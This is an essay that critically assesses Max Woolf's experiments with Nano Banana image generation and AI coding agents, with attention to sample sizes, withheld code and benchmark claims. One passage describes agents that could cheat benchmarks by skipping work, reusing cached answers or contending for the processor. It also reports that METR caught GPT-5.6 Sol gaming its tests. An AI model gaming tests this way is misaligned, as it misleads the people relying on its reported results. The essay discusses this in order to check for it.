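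Ugly Sonic was the clearest step backwards. Unlike the original, Pro goes through a "thinking" stage before it draws, and Woolf wondered whether it was correcting Ugly Sonic as if it were a badly drawn Sonic, but didn't test this. The seventeen-picture version also exceeded Pro's limit of 14 reference pictures, given in Google's documentation as quoted by Willison, but that can't explain the failure with two pictures.

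Woolf also devised a new test with answers that could be checked. Every Pokémon, a creature from the Nintendo games, has an official number. Woolf asked Pro for a grid of the 64 Pokémon whose numbers are the first 64 primes, each drawn in a style that depended on how many digits its number had. Woolf checked the grid by hand and found every number and creature correct. Pro followed the style instructions much less well, and the Japanese woodblock style for three-digit numbers was almost entirely missing.

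### How many runs lie behind a picture

The November post shows one picture for each version of a prompt and doesn't say how many runs Woolf made. This doesn't matter for some claims. One good picture is enough to refute the belief that all AI images look like ChatGPT's, just as one model that counted correctly was enough in the "blueberry" test.

Woolf also claimed that Nano Banana follows prompts extremely well. Whether it does depends on how often it succeeds. By the Wilson formula, one success in one run is compatible with a true success rate from 21 to 100 percent. Ten successes in ten runs would raise the lower end to 72 percent, and the runs would cost about 40 cents. One Hacker News reader said the model sometimes added a fireplace to a room or a garage to a house, even when told in capital letters not to.

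On the gemimg page, Woolf says the need for cherry-picking is "surprisingly minimal". The model usually followed the prompt on the first try, and Woolf fixed obvious mistakes by changing the prompt. But rewriting a prompt until the picture comes out well is also a form of selection. Woolf went through 28 versions of the prompt for the last picture in the post, which shows Mario, Mickey Mouse and other characters in a nightclub. Woolf was looking for the most interesting result, so the first 27 weren't necessarily failures. Woolf included some of the final wording, such as the order of the characters from left to right, because ambiguities in earlier versions had kept producing unintended results.

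Woolf, posting as minimaxir, gave the number 28 in the Hacker News discussion and guessed that the experiments had cost about 5 dollars, excluding one expensive set of character tests. At 4 cents each, 5 dollars pays for about 125 pictures. The post shows about 16 Nano Banana pictures outside those character tests, so Woolf made roughly eight for each one shown. This estimate is rough, partly because Woolf cut some experiments from the post. It suggests moderate selection, and Woolf could easily have put these numbers next to the pictures.

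### The ChatGPT comparison and the withheld script

Woolf also gave the kitten prompt to ChatGPT and judged the result worse. One easily checked fault is that only the middle kitten had two eye colours, and they were the wrong ones. But Woolf used the ChatGPT app for this picture and the API for Nano Banana. They explained in a footnote that OpenAI required identity verification for API access to its image model, and they refused to give the company their legal ID. That was a reasonable choice, but it means ChatGPT's hidden instructions may have affected the picture. Because the comparison relies on one try in the ChatGPT app, it is weak evidence about which model was better.

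For the expensive character tests, Woolf used an unreleased script that expanded a short description of a character into a very detailed one, with labelled entries for clothing, pose and many other attributes. In the post, Woolf used it to generate a description of about 2,600 tokens for a man who was equal parts paladin, pirate and Starbucks barista. Woolf said they normally release every script, but withheld this one because extensive testing showed that it could lean too heavily on stereotypes. Safeguards had reduced the problem, but Woolf still worried about unexpected harm.

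Readers lose fairly little because Woolf published the barista's full description and the prompts, so anyone can repeat the image test and check the picture against the description entry by entry. They still can't check how often the script produced stereotypes or how well the safeguards worked, and they don't know how many characters Woolf tried before choosing this one.

The case for withholding the script is also weaker than the case for withholding the list of offensive prompts. Anyone can ask a language model for a detailed character, so keeping the script private prevents little harm. Still, publishing a tool known to produce stereotypes could spread them to other people's projects, and Woolf had no duty to take that risk to share a joke about a barista. A few sample descriptions from before and after the safeguards would have let readers judge the problem without giving them the tool.

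Google now calls the original Nano Banana a "legacy" model and recommends Nano Banana 2.1 for new projects. *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese version of Google's retirement schedule, gave October 2026 as the original's earliest shutdown date. OpenAI announced its latest image model in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) on 4 November. Woolf's comparison of Nano Banana with ChatGPT is therefore more than a year out of date, but readers can still try the kitten prompt on the new models.

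## Showing the evidence for claims about coding agents

In May 2025 Woolf thought coding agents were mostly hype. They saw agents as largely a new name for a 2022 method of letting a language model decide when to use outside tools, and had found no new use for them. They had also heard of people accidentally spending hundreds of dollars on agents without solving their coding problems. Vibe coding, in which a person describes a program and lets an agent write it, might get Woolf 80 percent of the way, but they had "little desire to even experiment" with it. They added, however, that a post on Hacker News might change their mind.

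These doubts were reasonable but mostly secondhand. Woolf had tried GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and found it distracting. They described no test of an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code. By February 2026, Woolf remembered this a little differently, writing that the hype had been out of proportion to the results from their own use.

### How Woolf changed their mind

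The February post *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail* (Woolf, 2026) opens by rejecting articles that support their praise of agents with "vague anecdata". It describes a gradual change. In autumn 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5, used through Copilot, was no help with Woolf's data work and wrote overlong notebooks. In November Copilot added a feature to gemimg for cutting up grids of images. It mixed up rows and columns, but more specific prompts fixed that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a few days before Thanksgiving, and Woolf had the holiday free to test it.

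Woolf first had Opus write a script that collects data about a YouTube channel's videos. They chose this task because they had done it themselves in 2021 and could judge the new code. Opus's version worked on the first try and could collect data on up to 20,000 videos, but it also printed Woolf's secret API key on the screen. Opus then produced a notebook analysing the data and a small website showing each month's most popular videos.

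The next projects were in Rust, a language that produces very fast programs. Woolf admits to not knowing Rust well but could still judge what the programs did. In icon-to-image, which turns font icons into pictures, large icons had jagged curves because of a text-drawing library Woolf had chosen, and Opus replaced it. In miditui, a music composer that runs in a text window, Opus couldn't see the screen, and clicks landed in the wrong place after scrolling. Woolf found these bugs by using the program, as they had done for a living as a software tester.

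Woolf's simulation of bouncing balls, ballin, crashed after an upgrade to its physics library, apparently because of a fault in the library. More prompting didn't solve the problem. A programmer would normally send the library's developers a tiny program that triggers the crash, but Woolf had built ballin entirely through an agent and so couldn't write one. Someone who saw only the finished simulation wouldn't learn about this drawback of using an agent.

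### What Woolf released

| Project | Code | Prompts in the post or linked from it |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube script, notebook and website | Released | Printed in the post |
| icon-to-image | Released | Two of about ten |
| Word cloud maker | Not released | Described only |
| miditui | Released | Linked file |
| ballin | Released | Linked file |
| UMAP, HDBSCAN and boosted trees | Not released | Summary of eight prompts |
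| nndex | Released | None |

The prompt files for miditui and ballin show how Woolf asked for each program, but sending the same prompts again would not recreate it. An agent makes many choices between prompts, and each choice affects the code it works on next. A request to fix a misplaced click, for example, is useless if the new version doesn't have that bug. For this kind of test, a reader learns more from running the released program than from resending the prompts.

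Woolf also released two AGENTS.md files, one for Python and one for Rust. These files hold standing instructions that an agent reads when it works on a project, much like a system prompt. Woolf had Opus write the first version and then added their own rules, such as using a particular library for tables, keeping passwords out of the code and never using emoji. Woolf reported that Opus followed every rule, and suspected that the file might be the main difference between people who get good results from agents and people who get bad results.

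If that suspicion is right, it weakens Woolf's claim that Opus 4.5 and its successors were "an order of magnitude better" than models from a few months earlier. Woolf tried Sonnet 4.5 on data work, then tried Opus 4.5 on other tasks after writing the rule file and studying how to prompt agents. The model, the instructions and the tasks all changed at about the same time, so we can't tell from the post how much of the improvement came from the model. Running the YouTube prompt ten times with each model, with and without the file, would have helped separate the causes.

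### The eight-prompt plan

Woolf's most impressive claims are about speed. As a data scientist, Woolf wanted faster versions of three common algorithms:

- UMAP turns data with many columns into a map on which similar items are close together.
- HDBSCAN sorts items into clusters.
- Gradient-boosted trees make predictions by adding up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

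Woolf began with UMAP, using OpenAI's Codex models. For the algorithms that followed, they gave the agent eight prompts in order, which in shortened form told it to:

1. Write the package to a specification, then write benchmarks (timed tests of the program) with data of typical sizes.
2. Clean up the code and make it faster.
3. Look for weaknesses in extreme cases, and for each one propose a solution and estimate its effect.
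4. Use those findings to speed up every benchmark until the gains stop, without tailoring the code to the benchmarks' inputs.
5. Add settings tuned to the data and the processor, and speed up every benchmark again.
6. Make the package usable from Python.
7. Write Python benchmarks and a script that compares the package with an existing one.
8. Make the output more like that of a trusted program, after an accusation that the agent may have cheated.

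The accusation of cheating is there because the easiest way to make a program faster is to have it do less work. An agent could skip some of the calculation and improve every benchmark while getting a slightly wrong answer. Comparing the output with a trusted program's can expose this. When the output is a list of n predictions, Woolf suggests using the mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|, where aᵢ is the new program's prediction for item i and bᵢ is the trusted program's. An error near zero means the two programs' predictions differ very little on average.

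This is a sensible safeguard, though the agent being checked also writes much of the check. Woolf found that an agent could distort benchmarks without exactly cheating, either by storing and reusing answers from earlier runs or by running several benchmarks at once so that they competed for the processor. Woolf added rules against both to the AGENTS.md files. Later models have given more reason for such caution. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, noted that the evaluation group METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gaming its tests often enough to distort the measurements.

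The speed target was unclear. Woolf told the agent to make all benchmarks "run 60% or quicker (1.4x faster)", but a program that takes 60 percent of the original time is about 1.67 times as fast, not 1.4. Two of the eight prompts set this target, so an agent that just met it both times would end up about 2.8 or 2.0 times as fast, depending on the reading. Woolf reported gains of at least two to three times, which fits either one. The ambiguity affects when an agent may stop, though it doesn't make the measured speeds wrong. Anyone repeating the plan should pick one number.

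Woolf then found that two models did better than one. Woolf had Codex speed up the code, Opus speed it up again, and Opus then bring the output closer to the trusted program's without slowing any benchmark by more than 5 percent. Codex often made the code 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and Opus then sped it up by even more. Icon-to-image and the word cloud maker both became six times as fast as the agents' earlier versions, though those may have been slow.

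### The reported speedups

For the three algorithms, Woolf compared the agents' code with packages that other people had written:

| Algorithm | Speed against a Rust package | Speed against a Python package |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 2 to 10x (fast-umap) | 9 to 30x (umap) |
| HDBSCAN | 23 to 100x (hdbscan) | 3 to 10x (hdbscan) |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.1 to 1.5x (treeboost) | 24 to 42x for training, 1 to 5x for prediction (xgboost) |

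Woolf did not release the code behind any of these numbers with the post, explaining that machine-learning algorithms need extra care and testing first. That is a good reason to wait, but it meant readers had to trust the figures without being able to check the code.

The size of the speedup depends heavily on which package the agents' code is compared with. Their HDBSCAN was up to 100 times as fast as the Rust package but only 3 to 10 times as fast as the Python one, so the Rust package must be fairly slow, and the Python comparison is more useful. The training speed against xgboost most needs checking, because training time depends on the number and depth of the trees, and the comparison is fair only if both programs build similar ones. Woolf says the outputs were within a "similarity tolerance" of the established programs' outputs, but doesn't give the tolerance. UMAP is even harder to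 compare, because it starts partly at random and two correct maps of the same data can look different.

Woolf measured all of this on one MacBook Pro. The plan also called for the agent to tune the code to the processor, so the advantage could shrink on a different machine.

Another weakness of the result against treeboost is that the final score came from the same benchmarks the agent had optimised for. At first treeboost was four times as fast as the agents' code, so Woolf told Opus 4.6 to optimise the code until it won every benchmark, and it did. To get from four times slower to 1.1 to 1.5 times faster, Opus had to speed up the code about 4.4 to 6 times, which is impressive if the output stayed correct. Datasets that the agent had never seen would make a fairer test, but Woolf reports none. Readers know about the early result only because Woolf disclosed it in a footnote.

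### nndex as proof

Woolf expected people to dismiss these figures and called that fair. To show that they weren't making things up, Woolf released the search package, nndex, on the day of the post. nndex stores each item as a vector, a list of numbers, and finds the items most similar to a query. It first scales every vector to length 1, so the similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product, Σaᵢbᵢ, and a search is mostly multiplying and adding.

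nndex is a good choice for a public test because its calculation has only one right answer, and numpy, the standard Python library for numerical work, can do the same calculation. In Woolf's comparison, nndex and numpy returned the same items, with almost no difference in similarity scores.

nndex only tied with numpy at first. Woolf then had Opus add BLAS, a type of library for very fast calculations with tables of numbers, and nndex became 1 to 5 times as fast as numpy on single queries and much faster on batches. This version of nndex uses BLAS only on macOS. On Windows and Linux, numpy still wins, as Woolf admits in another footnote.

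Nine months later, the PyPI page for nndex 0.2.1 still opens with the claim that it is faster than numpy, and the note that BLAS is limited to macOS appears only near the end. The benchmark results section has a placeholder for images to come. nndex also saves the results of repeated queries by default, so a benchmark that repeats a query could time the retrieval of a saved result. Turning this setting off or using a new query each time would prevent this in a comparison with numpy.

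Some early users may not have been able to run it. In version 0.2.0, the PyPI download for recent Macs was 7.5 kilobytes, compared with 4.0 megabytes in 0.2.1. The smaller file almost certainly lacked the compiled program. Woolf fixed this, probably within hours, since Good First Issue lists the last code change as 27 February, the day of the post.

nndex supports Woolf's claim that agents could write fast and correct Rust code for a simple calculation on a Mac. It is much weaker evidence for a UMAP that runs 30 times as fast, because UMAP is far more complicated and its output is harder to check. For that, readers need rustlearn, the package in which Woolf planned to combine these algorithms with fast versions of the tools in scikit-learn, Python's standard machine-learning library. As of late May 2026, Woolf had not announced rustlearn in the blog's open-source posts. In July, Woolf (2026),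 in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, mentioned using GPT-5.5 to build and test several "ambitious" projects, but left them for another post.

### Does faster code have to be original?

Woolf argued that if an agent's code runs faster than any existing code, it "can't have been stolen" and must take an original approach. He was answering some critics who say that agents only repeat code they have seen on GitHub.

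Speed is only partial evidence that an agent didn't copy existing code. A program that is faster than every public one can't be an exact copy of any of them, but an agent could copy most of a program and improve the slowest part, or translate it into a faster language. It could also combine well-known techniques that nobody had yet applied to that algorithm, which is useful work but not an original approach. nndex gets some of its speed from BLAS and other existing libraries. Woolf also benchmarked the code against only a few popular packages, so a faster one could exist elsewhere. To find out whether the agents copied anything, someone would have to compare their code with public code.

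### What the critics said

Woolf shared the post on Hacker News as minimaxir (2026), under the same title. One commenter, 7777777phil, credited the results to expertise and detailed AGENTS.md files, and thought the Rust code was good because "someone who knows Rust was steering it". But Woolf didn't know Rust well enough to say whether the code followed good Rust style. This weakens Woolf's assurance that they reviewed all of nndex, because a reviewer with limited Rust can miss problems an expert would see. The commenter was still right that expertise mattered. Woolf knew what the algorithms should produce and how to test software, and wrote that agents work best for people who know enough to tell what should and shouldn't work.

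Another commenter, rudiksz, rejected reports of Claude writing good code, based on having seen what it could do. Willison, posting as simonw, replied that anyone who couldn't get usable code from Claude didn't know how to use it. Neither argument can be tested, because any success can be put down to low standards and any failure blamed on the user. With Woolf's released files, both could run the same prompt with the same AGENTS.md file and post the code, so they would at least be arguing about the same thing. Willison (2026) also recommended the post on his blog that day.

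Commenters on Lobsters, a forum for programmers, pointed out that a model's output depends on the prompt, the surrounding code and the tool that runs it. One objected that Woolf had used "order of magnitude" without measuring anything. The criticism is fair because the speedups compare programs with each other and don't measure how much better one model is than another.

Others disputed the word "skeptic" in the title. One called "I was a skeptic until now" Woolf's shtick, since an earlier post had described being won over by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another replied that Woolf had doubted particular tools at particular times without opposing AI in general. The second reading fits the record better, because Woolf dismissed coding agents in May 2025. Still, praise from a former doubter sounds more convincing than praise from a fan, though Woolf's earlier doubts don't affect the strength of the benchmarks.

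Woolf said that doubters deserve more evidence and more "checks and balances", but Woolf also wondered what to do about people who refuse to believe the evidence. The complaint is understandable, but in February the biggest speed claims were the ones nobody else could check.

Woolf doesn't hold every remark to this standard, and sometimes says so. In May 2025 they preferred Claude partly because it was "anecdotally" less robotic than ChatGPT. In May 2026 they judged the quality of the Chinese model Hy3 after what they called "nonscientific testing". Readers can tell from these labels not to rely too much on the remarks. But in July 2026 Woolf wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol lived up to the hype, without any such label or any examples of what it had built.

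### Agents in late 2026

Woolf's general claim that agents can write substantial working software looks modest beside later projects. In November 2026 Willison (2026) described an official emulator for Amazon's cloud services, which lets programmers test their software on a local copy without paying for the services themselves. A huge group of agents wrote it in Rust, making 29,684 recorded changes in the first three weeks, or about 1,400 a day. This count doesn't measure the quality of the work.

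Woolf's method has also become ordinary practice. Linacre (2026), in *Data Science in the Age of AI*, reports writing barely a line of code in the past year. Linacre maintains Splink, a package of more than 20,000 lines that matches records referring to the same person or thing. Linacre asked an agent to make Splink faster without changing its results. Like Woolf's plan, the request gives the agent one thing to improve and another to leave alone. Linacre argues that the better an agent can check its own work, the larger the task a person can safely give it.

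Agents still have trouble where the right answer depends on specialist experience. In October, Ma (2026) described in *Live-demoing data science in the age of agents* how an agent reanalysed Ma's published enzyme data in front of an audience. The agent made the charts quickly but struggled with a calculation about how mutations affect one another, which Ma knew from hard experience. Willison (2026) quoted a similar view from Graham Dumpleton, who wrote the web server software mod_wsgi and was building a new project, Muru, with AI. Dumpleton said the AI might be doing much of the visible work, but a person still had to decide what wasn't yet good enough, and twenty years of mistakes with mod_wsgi helped him do that.
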